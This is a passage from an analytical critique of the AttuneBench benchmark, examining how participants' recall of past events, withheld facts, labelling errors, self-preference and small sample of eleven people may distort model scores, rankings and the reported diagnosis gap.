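The tense a person uses could indicate how strongly they feel. Pillemer, Desrochers and Ebanks (1998), in *Remembering the past in the present*, found that people shifted abruptly into the present tense when recalling many kinds of event, including a veteran describing fighting in Italy in the Second World War. *Experiencing Traumatic Violence*, a case study from 2025, describes a man who used the past tense for the background to a knife attack ("there was a knock at my window") and the present tense for the attack itself. The researchers interpret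 the shift as a sign that he was reliving it.

PsyPost's *Ruminating about negative life events makes them feel closer in time* describes three experiments in which people who dwelt on a bad experience came to feel that it had happened more recently. A participant who still broods over a lost job might write about it as current without meaning to mislead.

If AttuneBench's participants used the present tense because they were reliving an event, their tags probably fit their words fairly well. But if they used it to make an old story suit the task, their words may suggest much stronger feelings than they had. Lubrano and colleagues' account of the feedback doesn't show which was more common.

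It is also unclear whether writing in the present tense can make a feeling return. The Association for Psychological Science's *Language and Emotion* describes four experiments by Will Hart on a related question, in which people described events as ongoing ("I was running") or completed ("I ran"). Hart reported that describing an event as ongoing strengthened its effect on mood. *Psychological Science* later retracted the paper reporting these experiments (*Retraction of “Unlocking Past Emotion”*), so it should not count as evidence here.

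AttuneBench's mood ratings can't show whether retelling a past event revived the participant's feelings or whether those feelings had faded. Participants' negative feeling rose by at least five points in 51 of the 200 conversations, and neither positive nor negative feeling changed much in 78. Retold events could be common in either group.

A test can be unfair even when the tag is accurate. The participant knows that the job loss is long past, which shapes what they feel and want, but the evaluated model does not have this information. Its wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of how well it would respond to someone who had just lost their job, which is the situation the transcript describes.

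### How to measure the effect

The AttuneBench team could measure much of this by asking a few extra questions after participants finish labelling each session. Participants would say when the main event happened, whether it was resolved, and whether their tags described what they felt during the conversation or what they remembered feeling at the time of the event. The team could also add Hoehne and Zimprich's question about how feelings have changed, with little rewording. These answers would be self-reports too, but people probably remember whether they lost a job this week or two years ago better than they remember how frightened they were.

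The date of an event would not be enough to establish whether it was still causing difficulties. Someone who divorced five years ago may still be fighting over custody. The comparison should be between events that were over and events that were still causing difficulties, with opinion-based conversations kept separate.

It should also compare conversations from the same person wherever possible. In Hoehne and Zimprich's data, differences between people accounted for 42 to 56 per cent of the variation in whether and how feelings about negative events had changed. If one participant mostly told old stories and another mostly discussed current problems, a difference between the two people could look like an effect of time. Topic could confound the comparison in the same way. Models' average composite score was lowest on romantic relationships, at 49.7, compared with 51.6 for the next lowest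 topic. Old breakups presented as new ones might contribute to that gap, but so might the difficulty of the subject.

The team could then run each model twice on the conversations about past events, once with the original transcript and once with a line added at the start, such as "The participant lost this job two years ago and has since found another." With nothing else changed, any consistent improvement would come from the added line. If scores barely changed, either the missing dates had done little harm or the models had made poor use of the added line. Giving human readers the same transcripts, with and without the line, would help distinguish between these explanations.

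This could also work for the existing 200 conversations if the team can still reach the participants and ask them to reread their transcripts and date the events. The participants' profiles, which record whether they had recently gone through a major life change or a traumatic event, offer a weaker check. If someone who reported no recent change talked about a sudden divorce, that conversation would be worth rechecking, though the divorce could have happened after they filled in the profile.

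For new conversations, the simplest improvement would be to tell participants that they can describe old events if they say when the events happened. Participants can change a name or city for privacy without affecting what a reader would expect them to feel, but changing the date often affects it.

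## What do participants withhold or alter, and how does that affect the labels?

AttuneBench's participants had several chances to leave things out of their conversations, and the research team encouraged some of these omissions. Lubrano and colleagues can't say how much is missing, because a transcript doesn't record what someone decided not to type. Participants labelled their conversations knowing what they had left out, which is information the evaluated models don't have.

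### Where information leaves the record

| Point | What goes missing | Is it a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting applicants who are willing to discuss sensitive topics | People who find such conversations too difficult | Yes, against distress |
| Letting participants change topic | Conversations a participant would find distressing | Yes, against distress |
| Discomfort during the conversation | Facts and feelings the participant would rather not type | No |
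| Encouraging participants to omit or modify identifying details | Names, places, jobs and sometimes relevant circumstances | Yes, for privacy |
| Removing identifying details by hand afterwards | Details that the participant left in | Yes, for privacy |

Selection and topic changes remove whole conversations. The labels on the remaining conversations may be good, but the benchmark probably contains fewer of the hardest ones. Participants who completed fewer conversations could avoid more topics. The participant who completed 50, one on each topic, could only postpone the unwelcome topics, while the participant who completed two could have avoided almost any topic.

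Omissions and redaction leave conversations in the benchmark incomplete. Participants and the original model had both seen the unredacted text when the participants gave their labels. For one yes-or-no label, participants said whether the reply reflected "a specific detail from your message". If a reviewer later removed that detail, an evaluated model has less evidence for the participant's answer, even if the answer was correct when given.

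Careful researchers would keep all four safeguards, because the transcripts are public and someone who describes a brother's addiction or a former partner's affair also reveals things about people who never agreed to take part. But researchers can protect privacy and still tell readers that something has changed.

*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) tested ways to let participants remove identifying information from their transcripts. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Some could then edit their transcript freely, some could edit it with suggestions from a language model, and the rest could not edit it. People who received suggestions removed 41.2 per cent of the identifying information, mostly by replacing it with a labelled placeholder or a vaguer phrase such as "local school district". Those who edited freely ended up with 2.6 per cent more identifying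 information than before, because some added detail. The answers were about equally relevant, clear and specific in all three groups, although a language model did the rating.

When a participant replaces a detail with a placeholder, later readers can see that something is missing, but they cannot detect a deleted sentence or distinguish a changed answer from a true one. In 3 of the 24 messages that people edited freely, they had changed an answer, for example from 2018 to 2023. Li, Xiao and Li could identify these changes because they had both the original and edited versions. AttuneBench's participants made their changes while typing, so there is no original to compare.

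### Why a better model can't recover a missing fact

Suppose a participant gets the topic of marriage and writes, "My husband wants me at his work party on Friday and I really don't want to go." She doesn't mention that she stopped drinking two months ago. The original model suggests she go for an hour, have a glass of wine and leave early.

That advice would be reasonable for someone shy or tired, but it is risky for her. She tags the turn "scared", says she would have wanted the reply to identify potential risks, and prefers a reply that helps her say no. An evaluated model given only her message might predict "irritable", no need to mention risks, and a preference for the friendly advice about going. All three predictions fit what she wrote, but the scoring program would mark them wrong.

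More generally, suppose many people could have written the same message, and a share *h* of them are hiding a fact that reverses their answer to a yes-or-no question. The best a model can do is give the majority's answer every time, so its highest possible accuracy is

max(*h*, 1 − *h*)

If 10 per cent of participants hide a fact that determines their answer to a question, no model can be expected to exceed 90 per cent accuracy on it. AttuneBench's best model predicted participants' preferred behaviours with 82.7 per cent accuracy. Nobody knows how much missing facts, careless labels and poor predictions each contribute to the remaining 17.3 per cent.

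The evaluated model may get some of the missing information from participants' ideal replies. Participants wrote these replies knowing the whole story, and the model reads them when it predicts which reply the participant preferred. If the woman's ideal reply mentions staying sober, the model can infer what she had left out, but only after it has predicted her feelings and preferred behaviours for that turn.

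A missing fact about the user can make a reply look better or worse than it is. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), judges rated the safety of chatbots' advice out of 7, with and without information about the user. Health advice to moderately vulnerable users scored about 5 without this information and about 4 with it. For the least vulnerable users, the information left the rating the same or raised it slightly.

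### Ordinary users leave things out too

A defender of AttuneBench could reply that chatbots routinely work with missing facts. The woman in the example might not tell a chatbot at home about her drinking either, and a model that guesses well from partial information is useful.

*What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of large collections of real chatbot conversations, describes people who ask for a diagnosis or treatment and only later mention relevant medical history. One person asked how to lower a laboratory value, then revealed that a clinician had said the problem was genetic and nothing could be done about it. People may also leave things out by accident. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 6 of 15 participants worried that they would forget to tell a chatbot something important about their symptoms.

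This defence works only if AttuneBench's participants left out the same kinds of things as ordinary users, and about as often. Someone who brings their own problem to a chatbot risks getting worse advice if they hide a relevant fact. But AttuneBench's participants were discussing a topic that the software had chosen, and their pay didn't depend on the quality of the advice, so they had less reason to be thorough. The team had also advised them to omit or change identifying details, which many users would not think to do.

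People can also fill in gaps during an ordinary conversation. A chatbot can ask the woman why she doesn't want to go to the party, and she may explain. An evaluated model can't ask her. It has the information about her drinking only if the original model asked and she answered, and only from that turn onwards.

### How much people hold back, and from whom

Withholding is common even when it could damage a person's health. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 American adults in two online samples. They asked whether people had ever avoided telling a health care provider any of seven things, including that they disagreed with a recommendation or weren't taking medication as instructed. In the sample with an average age of 36, 81.1 per cent said they had, compared with 61.4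 per cent in the sample aged 50 and over. The most common reason was that they didn't want the clinician to judge or lecture them, but in about a third of cases they hadn't thought the information mattered.

Therapy clients report similar behaviour. Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists* describes research by Matthew Blanchard, Melanie Love and Barry Farber, who asked 547 clients whether they had ever lied to their therapist about any of 58 topics. Ninety-three per cent had lied about at least one. The most common lie, admitted by 54 per cent, was about how bad they felt. Models tested on AttuneBench have to predict this kind of information. Almost a third of clients had lied about their drug or alcohol use, according to Time.

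These figures include anyone who had ever held something back, even once, so they don't show how often people withhold something in a single conversation. Rates from a clinic also may not apply elsewhere. *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a review by Tourangeau and Yan (2007), concludes that misreporting on sensitive topics is common but depends largely on the situation, including the survey's design and whether the person has anything embarrassing to report.

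What people disclose depends partly on whether they think someone is listening. In *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014), an animated character on a screen interviewed people about their mental health. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the character and others that a person in another room did. Those who believed a person was involved reported more fear of being judged (18.6 against 16.5 on the team's scale) and scored higher on a measure of trying to make a good impression (59.8 against 56.3). Whether a person was actually in control made no difference to either result. One participant who had been told about the listeners said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

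The effects are modest, and the second only just reached statistical significance. The team also excluded more than a third of the 239 people it recruited, including those who didn't believe what they had been told about who was in control. These results concern how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. The team's university, USC, says that people were also more honest about their symptoms when they believed nobody was observing, but this comes from an article about a journal version of the research, which probably uses the same interviews.

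People who use chatbots privately often describe telling them more than they would tell a person. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) said they did so because the conversations felt private and free of judgement. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a student reported sharing fears with ChatGPT that would be hard to share even with a close friend. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) warns that users may wrongly assume their chats have protections similar to those for conversations with a therapist, which may explain some of this openness.

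Other users are more careful. People interviewed for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) worried that companies might store or share what they said, or lose it in a data breach. For *A Conditional Companion* (2026), Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the UK with mental health conditions who used language models for support. The participants liked being able to disclose things at their own pace, but many took steps to protect their privacy, and they considered the models unsuitable for crises and trauma.

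Talking to a machine should have made it easier for AttuneBench's participants to be open. But the consent statement told them that Pareto would collect their responses and might share anonymised results publicly, so they probably held back more than they would have in a chat they believed nobody else would read. The team had selected people who said they were willing to discuss sensitive topics, which would have had the opposite effect. None of these studies compares the same people in private and observed conversations with a chatbot, so the size of the difference is unknown.

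Some groups may also withhold more than others. Levy and colleagues found that women, younger people and people in poorer health were somewhat more likely to have withheld something. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports that women and younger people were also more likely to hide potentially life-threatening situations. If AttuneBench's participants with a reported diagnosis wrote less openly about their feelings than the others, models would track their emotions less accurately even if every label were correct.

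### Were participants more guarded about romance?

Lubrano and colleagues suggest that discomfort may have made participants more guarded on emotionally charged subjects, and that this may partly explain why models did worst on romantic relationships. They name three charged subjects, which have very different scores:

| Topic category | Average composite score | Named as emotionally charged |
|---|---|---|
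| Politics | 53.3 | Yes |
| Money | 53.2 | Yes |
| Work or school | 53.0 | |
| Family | 53.0 | |
| Hobbies | 52.8 | |
| Entertainment | 52.6 | |
| Friends | 52.6 | |
| Religion | 51.8 | |
| Physical health | 51.6 | |
| Romantic relationships | 49.7 | Yes |

Ten of the 11 models scored lowest on romantic relationships, while GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on religion. The paper's text gives margins of 0.7 to 4.6 points for the other ten, but its table of scores gives margins of 0.2 to 3.4. Scores on both emotion measures were also lowest for romantic relationships, as we would expect if participants had feelings that they didn't write about.

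The results for politics and money count against this explanation. If charged subjects make people guarded and guardedness lowers scores, models should have done badly on these two subjects too, but they did best on them. Perhaps people can discuss immigration or the cost of living without revealing much about themselves, while a conversation about intimacy or a breakup involves their own secrets and a partner's. That is plausible, but it was devised to fit the result, and other explanations fit equally well.

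Elsewhere in the paper, Lubrano and colleagues attribute the low score to "interpersonal complexity" and "ambiguous preference signals", which could make romance difficult even if participants told the model everything. The PANAS also has no words for love or jealousy, so even a fully open participant would have had trouble choosing accurate tags. Some participants may also have described old breakups as if they had just happened.

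The result could also be due to chance. With 200 conversations and ten categories, there should be about 20 conversations on romance. For each model, the harder half of all conversations scored about 8 to 14 points lower than the easier half. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 6.9. The average of 20 conversations would then have a standard error of

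6.9 / √20 ≈ 1.5

The average for romantic relationships was 2.7 points below the overall average. Even if the topic made no difference, the lowest of ten such averages would typically be about 2.4 points below it.

The agreement between models doesn't rule out chance, because they all read the same conversations. We would also expect the three most active participants to have supplied, on average, about 13 of the 20, so one participant who was unusually private about their love life could have lowered the score for the whole category.

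### What ratings of discomfort and omission would show

Lubrano and colleagues did not ask participants how uncomfortable they had been, but they say future versions should. It would be at least as useful to also ask whether participants left out or changed anything that affected how they felt or what they wanted, without requiring them to say what it was.

Both questions are needed because people can feel uncomfortable and still tell the whole story, or feel at ease and leave out an important fact because it didn't seem relevant. Many of the patients surveyed by Levy and colleagues had left out facts for that reason.

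If models scored lowest on romance because participants were guarded about it, participants should report more omissions on that topic than on others. Models should also do worse on conversations with omissions than on complete conversations by the same person. Most importantly, the gap between romance and other topics should shrink when the comparison includes only complete conversations. If romance still had the lowest score by a similar margin, guardedness would be an unlikely explanation.

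Participants could also mark the turns that an omission affected. The team could then report scores with and without those turns, so that benchmark users could see how much the omissions changed the results.

The public dataset allows a rough check of whether participants were more guarded about romance. If they described their emotions as "Implied or indirect" more often for romance than for other topics, or wrote shorter messages, that would be weak evidence of guardedness, because people can also be brief or indirect when they have nothing to hide.

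A stronger test would ask participants to write down the missing fact in a private note after they finished labelling. The team could then run each model with and without the note, as it could with and without the dates of past events. Researchers have to ask because they don't already know what a real person is hiding, as they would with a simulated user they had invented.

Some participants might agree to share what they had left out. In the study by Li, Xiao and Li, all 122 people who had the chance to edit their transcripts let the researchers see the originals, although they could have refused without losing any pay. But they had been discussing job interviews, and people may be less willing to share a fact about their marriage that they had deliberately left out. The benchmark team would also have to send the notes to the companies whose models it was testing, or test only models it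 could run on its own computers.

Some omissions would still go unreported. Levy and colleagues expected that some people in their survey would not admit to withholding information, so the true rates would be higher than the reported ones. The same would probably apply here, since people who withhold a fact may not admit it when asked.

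## How far can these errors move scores, rankings and group comparisons?

Random mistakes in the labels pull models' scores closer together, but they don't usually change which model does better on a given measure. Differential error, which favours one model or is more common in one group of participants, can reverse a ranking or create a gap that isn't there. Among AttuneBench's main findings, the gap between participants with and without a reported diagnosis is the most exposed to this kind of error.

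### Random mistakes in yes-or-no labels

Suppose participants record the wrong answer to a share *e* of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes have nothing to do with what a model predicts. A model with true accuracy *a* matches the recorded answer when both are right, with probability *a*(1 − *e*), or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)*e*. Its observed accuracy is therefore

*e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

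If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, a perfect model would score only 90 per cent. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 82 per cent, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 74 per cent. The gap between those two shrinks from ten points to eight, but the better model should still come first.

The AttuneBench participant who labelled one conversation twice gives a rough idea of *e*. They reproduced 80.5 per cent of their earlier answers about preferred behaviour. If they made mistakes equally often on both occasions, and independently, then

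(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.805

which gives an *e* of about 0.11. We can then estimate a model's true accuracy by subtracting *e* from its observed accuracy and dividing by 1 − 2*e*. This is a simple case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction for measurement error that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models used as judges.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Expected score of a perfect model | Lowest model (observed 0.767) | Highest model (observed 0.827) |
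|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

With an *e* of 0.11, the models would be better at predicting preferences than their scores suggest, and the best would be close to the limit that the labels allow. But this estimate comes from one person and one conversation. If that conversation had the minimum of 50 yes-or-no answers, chance alone would allow an *e* anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.20.

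Mistral Large's score of 0.827 suggests an upper limit of about 17 per cent on the share of labels that are wrong at random. If the share were higher, even a perfect model would be expected to score below 0.827.

Larger studies suggest that 80 per cent agreement is not unusual. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered the same questions two weeks apart. They repeated 80 per cent of their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, but only 58 per cent of their answers about personality and 53 per cent of their choices in economic games. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports average consistency of 81.7 per cent across 17 tasks, with partial credit for similar answers to numerical questions. Many of these questions had more than two possible answers, so the figures can't be converted into *e*, but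 they show that consistency depends heavily on the type of question.

The same calculation is less convincing for choices between replies. The participant repeated 60 per cent of these, which would mean an *e* of about 0.28 and a score of 0.72 for a perfect model. But Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.775 on another participant's 37 conversations, so that error rate is unlikely to apply to everyone.

Random mistakes also can't explain why three models scored below 0.5 on pairwise accuracy. They pull scores towards 0.5 from both sides, so a model that scores 0.45 must tend to favour replies that participants liked less.

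### Mistakes that depend on the right answer

In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove that a perfect model still gets the highest expected score when some labels are wrong, under two fairly mild conditions. The chance of each mistake must depend only on the right answer, and people must record each right answer more often than they record any particular wrong answer in its place. The perfect model's expected score is then 1 minus the share of wrong labels.

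This doesn't guarantee that two imperfect models will be ranked correctly. Suppose half of the right answers are "yes", and tired participants record 30 per cent of these as "no" but never record a "no" as "yes".

| | Right when the answer is "yes" | Right when the answer is "no" | True accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 85% | 73% |
| Model B | 75% | 93% | 84% | 76.5% |

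When participants answer "no" too often, a model that also favors "no" can outscore a slightly better one. The AttuneBench data could contain this error, since participants answered at least 20 yes-or-no questions per turn and could easily have fallen into a habit of choosing one answer.

Mistakes can change the order of the composite scores even when they are evenly spread, because the composite combines measures with different amounts of error. Mistakes shrink the gaps between scores more on measures with worse labels, so those measures count for less than their official weights.

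Such errors often matter little for rankings. *DiagFlowBench* (2026) tests how models handle unexpected inputs in diagnostic conversations, using an automatic judge that sometimes disagrees with human reviewers. The paper calculates how far these disagreements could move the scores. In the worst case, one model's score would shift by 8.7 percentage points and eight of the ten would shift by less than 4, but no two models would change places because neighbouring models shift in the same direction.

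AttuneBench's composite scores are much closer together, with 4.2 points between first and last. Even assuming the labels were correct, Lubrano and colleagues could not reliably separate 20 of the 55 pairs of models, and they recommend reading the results as three rough tiers. The notes to AttuneBench's *Leaderboard* likewise describe the composite as "a summary for broad comparison, not a definitive ranking".

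### Participants judged their own writing

If participants favoured their own ideal replies because they had written them, a model could gain points just by recognising human writing.

Two of the three comparisons at each turn involve the participant's own reply, and the third is between the original model's two. Suppose participants prefer it in a share *w* of these comparisons. A model that always puts the human-written reply first, and guesses which of the other two the participant preferred, would have an expected pairwise accuracy of

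(2*w* + 0.5) / 3

If *w* were 0.72, this model would score about 0.646, the same as the top scorer, Opus 4.7, without using any information about the participant. A model that always put the human-written reply last would score about 0.35. A preference for polished, typical chatbot prose could therefore explain why some models scored below 0.5.

Some evidence suggests that people overvalue what they make. In *Neural correlates of overvaluation and the effort to save possessions*, participants rated pretzels they had decorated as nicer than other people's and worked harder to save their own. *Ownership Effect Can Be a Result of Other-Derogation* describes an experiment by De Dreu and van Knippenberg in which people put a higher price on their own arguments than on very similar arguments from others.

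A much larger study of writing found the opposite. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues. A language model then wrote its own version from the participant's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the participant could edit that version. Participants preferred the AI version in 63.0 per cent of 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7 per cent. About half of those who chose the AI version said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph had.

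So a preference for one's own writing is far from automatic. But participants in the study by Röttger and colleagues were choosing text that would present their opinion to other people, while AttuneBench's participants were writing the reply they wanted to receive, after seeing both of the model's attempts. We would expect AttuneBench's participants to prefer their own reply often. The benchmark is meant to measure preferences based on how well a reply met their needs, so their preference is an error only to the extent that it comes from having written the reply themselves.

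AttuneBench's models were not told who had written each reply. This matters because, in an experiment described in Princeton Center for Digital Humanities' *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025), 556 people and several language models judged the same text differently depending on who had supposedly written it. The models' bias towards text labelled as human was 2.5 times as strong as people's. AttuneBench's models could still have recognised participants' writing by its style. On a separate measure, Opus 4.6, which came second on pairwise accuracy, was the only model that slightly favoured participants' replies over its own drafts.

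The choice of overall winner depends on these comparisons. Pairwise accuracy makes up a third of the composite's evaluation term, so it can contribute up to 16.3 points. Subtracting that contribution changes the order considerably:

| Model | Composite (rank) | Points from pairwise accuracy | Remaining points (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 54.30 (1st) | 10.40 | 43.90 (4th) |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.71 (2nd) | 8.79 | 44.92 (1st) |
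| Opus 4.7 | 53.64 (3rd) | 10.55 | 43.09 (8th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.90 (5th) | 8.22 | 44.68 (3rd) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.23 (7th) | 7.35 | 44.88 (2nd) |

Removing the whole measure goes too far, since much of it probably reflects real preferences. But Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.5 by only 0.59 points, which corresponds to less than four percentage points of pairwise accuracy. If participants' attachment to their own writing raised Opus 4.6's score by that much more than GPT-5.5's, Opus 4.6 should not rank first.

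The AttuneBench team could check this by reporting how often participants preferred their own replies, and by scoring models only on the choice between the original model's two replies. But those two replies may be almost equally good, since they come from the same model. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) warns that such pairs are poor for ranking models, because the scoring treats one reply as correct even when there is no stable best answer.

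### Why agreement between 11 models doesn't confirm the diagnosis gap

On average, the 11 models scored 0.310 on Emotion VA for participants who reported no diagnosis and 0.202 for those who reported at least one. Pareto calls this 35 per cent drop the "clinical affect gap". An earlier project page, *How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?*, attributes it to the complexity of emotional expression in people with these conditions.

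All 11 models showed the gap, but they were not independent tests, because they read the same conversations and were scored against the same tags. The 1 in 2,048 chance that 11 independent tests would all point in this direction if there were no difference therefore doesn't apply. If one group's tags are harder to predict for any reason, every model will do worse on that group. Testing more models on the same data would not show whether the participants' feelings or their labels were responsible.

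Nine of the 11 models also had higher composite scores for participants with a reported diagnosis, with an overall average of 52.8 against 51.9 for those without one. This complicates the claim that models serve participants with diagnoses worse. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that participants with anxiety or depression may have given clearer signals, including more frequent tags.

How much differential error distorts a comparison depends on how unevenly it affects the groups. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) sets out the relation for yes-or-no labels:

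measured gap − true gap = *b*₁ − *b*₂

Here *b* is the amount by which errors raise or lower a group's average. Suppose a share *p* of the group's true answers are "yes", a share *α* of true "no" answers are recorded as "yes", and a share *β* of true "yes" answers are recorded as "no". Then *b* is *α*(1 − *p*) − *βp*. Two groups with the same error rates can have different values of *b* if *p* differs between them. The measured gap between the groups is correct only when their values of *b* are equal.

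Crayton asked six language models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer recorded whether each reply made an unsupported claim. The scorer appeared accurate overall, with an F1 of 0.916, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6 and 33.3 per cent of acceptable replies, depending on the prompt. By the scorer's labels, unsupported claims were 9.3 percentage points more common when the prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it was neutral. When another language model relabelled the same replies, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

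Correcting the errors by formula did not help much. The correction reduced one measured difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an uncertainty range of −14.6 to 19.7. Crayton also had a second set of labels to compare with the first. AttuneBench has only one set of labels for participants' feelings, and a second set from outside readers would not be a better guide to what participants felt.

### People in the wrong diagnostic group

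If a participant who reported no diagnosis has an unidentified condition, and their conversations resemble those of the diagnosed group, the measured gap between the two groups will be too small.

Suppose 20 of the 107 "no diagnosis" conversations came from such a person, and models averaged 0.202 on them. The other 87 conversations would then average

(107 × 0.310 − 20 × 0.202) / 87 ≈ 0.335

and the true gap would be about 0.133, rather than 0.108. More generally, if a share *m* of the conversations in the group without diagnoses belong in the other group, and a share *k* of the conversations in the diagnosed group belong in the first, then

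measured gap = true gap × (1 − *m* − *k*)

This formula assumes that misplaced participants are typical of the group they belong to. With thousands of people that could be roughly true, but with 11, any one of them may be unusual. Suppose the participant with 41 conversations had an undiagnosed condition but was very easy to read, with an average Emotion VA of 0.40. Moving them to the other group would change the averages to about 0.254 and 0.263, so the gap would disappear.

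*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that filing questions under the wrong subject barely changed how models ranked within subjects. Even with 30 per cent of questions misfiled, the rankings had an average correlation of about 0.96 with the original ones. But that test moved individual questions and compared model rankings. In AttuneBench, one wrong diagnosis puts all of a person's conversations in the wrong group, and the disputed result is a difference between groups of people.

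### How tagging habits could create the gap

How many tags participants use, and on how many turns, affects the emotion scores even when a model understands two people equally well.

Suppose two participants feel the same mixture of fear and distress, and a model predicts "nervous" for both. The first tags only "nervous", so the model's F1 for that turn is 1. The second tags "nervous", "scared", "upset" and "distressed", so the prediction matches only one of four tags and the F1 is 0.4.

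Tagging fewer turns could also lower the scores. If the scoring program gives no credit when a model predicts a feeling for an untagged turn, a model that earns 0.5 on every tagged turn would average 0.31 for someone who tags 62 per cent of their turns and 0.20 for someone who tags 40 per cent. That would reproduce the whole gap without any difference in understanding.

These are illustrations, not findings about the participants. If people with anxiety or depression did tag more often, as Lubrano and colleagues suggest, the first explanation is more plausible than the second. The two groups may also differ in how easily they name their feelings or how openly they write about them.

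A researcher could use the public dataset to check the cause of this gap by scoring a program that never reads the conversation and predicts the same common tag at every turn. If its score also fell by about a third for participants with a reported diagnosis, most of the gap would probably come from the way they used the tags. If its score stayed the same, the models' failure to read these participants would become a more likely explanation.

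Differences in mood can explain only part of the gap. Models averaged 0.195 on conversations after which participants felt more negative, compared with 0.286 when they felt more positive, 0.256 when their mood was stable and 0.345 when both kinds of feeling had increased. If the group with diagnoses contained all 40 of the negative conversations and otherwise only stable ones, its average would be about 0.23, compared with 0.285 for the other group. Even this extreme split would account for only half of the gap.

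### Eleven people rather than 200 conversations

A perfectly labelled benchmark could still give misleading group differences if it included too few people. In AttuneBench, a few participants dominate both of the groups being compared.

The participant with 41 conversations reported no diagnosis, according to details of the pilot. The group sizes then add up only if the participant with 50 conversations reported a diagnosis and the one with 37 did not. So two people supplied 78 of the 107 conversations in the group without a diagnosis, and one person supplied 50 of the 93 in the diagnosed group. Those two people could account for the entire gap in Emotion VA if they averaged 0.35 and everyone else without a diagnosis scored the same as the diagnosed group.

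Participants who reported autism or ADHD contributed 43 conversations in total, so the person who contributed 50 cannot be one of them. The other four participants with diagnoses contributed exactly 43 between them, so all four must have reported autism or ADHD. Only the person with 50 conversations reported anxiety or depression without autism or ADHD. When Lubrano and colleagues conclude that the two diagnostic groups differ qualitatively, they are largely comparing that person with one or two others.

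There is some evidence that the main gap doesn't depend on this one participant. Pareto reports that Emotion VA was also much lower for the autism or ADHD group, which doesn't include that participant.

Conversations from the same person tend to be alike, so each additional one provides less new information than a conversation with someone new. Let *ρ* be the correlation between conversations from the same participant, and *nᵢ* the number that participant *i* contributed. The effective number of independent conversations is approximately

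200 / (1 + *ρ*(Σ*nᵢ*² / 200 − 1))

Participants contributed 2, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 12, 20, 37, 41 and 50 conversations. If *ρ*, the correlation between conversations from the same participant, is 0.1, the 200 conversations provide about as much information as 49 independent ones, and the margin of error for an average is about twice as wide as it would be if all 200 were independent. The effective number is 78 if *ρ* is 0.05 and 19 if it is 0.3. These values of *ρ* are assumptions, because Lubrano and colleagues don't report the correlation, though they acknowledge that their tests may overstate the sample size.

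This matters less when comparing two models, because both are tested on the same conversations and many of the differences between participants cancel out. Those differences don't cancel out when comparing diagnostic groups, because each group is made up of different participants.

A safer test would calculate an average for each participant and compare the five people who reported a diagnosis with the six who didn't. There are 462 ways to divide 11 people into groups of five and six, so the chance that the five with diagnoses would have the five lowest averages at random is 1 in 462, or about 0.002. No result from this test could be stronger, so it could never reach the 0.001 level that Lubrano and colleagues report for some comparisons between diagnostic groups.

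They did check some of their other results separately for each participant. An Opus model had the highest pairwise accuracy for 7 of the 11 participants. If all 11 models were equally likely to come first, we would expect an Opus model to lead for about two participants, with about a 1 in 900 chance of seven or more. An Opus model also had the highest composite score for seven participants.

The size of the lead still depends on individual participants. Opus 4.7's pairwise accuracy ranged from 0.542 for one participant to 0.775 for another. Without the 37 conversations from the higher-scoring participant, its overall score would fall from 0.646 to about 0.616.

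Mistral Large's lead over Opus 4.7 in predicting preferred behaviour is also firmer than Lubrano and colleagues claim. They write that it did better for 9 of the 11 participants, but their table shows it ahead for all 11. Its overall first place is less secure, because it was the best of all the models for only two participants.

These checks show that most of the rankings don't depend on one or two people, but they can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. If all 11 participants favoured their own writing, the same models could benefit in every participant's results. The checks also leave out Emotion VA, the measure behind the diagnosis gap.

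### Which findings are most exposed?

The findings can be ranked by how easily errors in self-reports could change them. The ranking is a judgement based on the kind of label, the size of the result and the number of participants.

| Finding | How error could change it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Models predict most answers about what the original model did | Some of the questions ask for opinions | Low |
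| Mistral Large predicts preferred behaviour better than Opus 4.7 | Participants' mistakes match Mistral Large's habits | Fairly low |
| Opus models lead on pairwise accuracy | Participants favour their own writing | Moderate |
| The order of the composite scores | Small changes in pairwise accuracy | High for neighbouring models |
| Accuracy on observed behaviour falls late in conversations | Tired participants make more mistakes | High |
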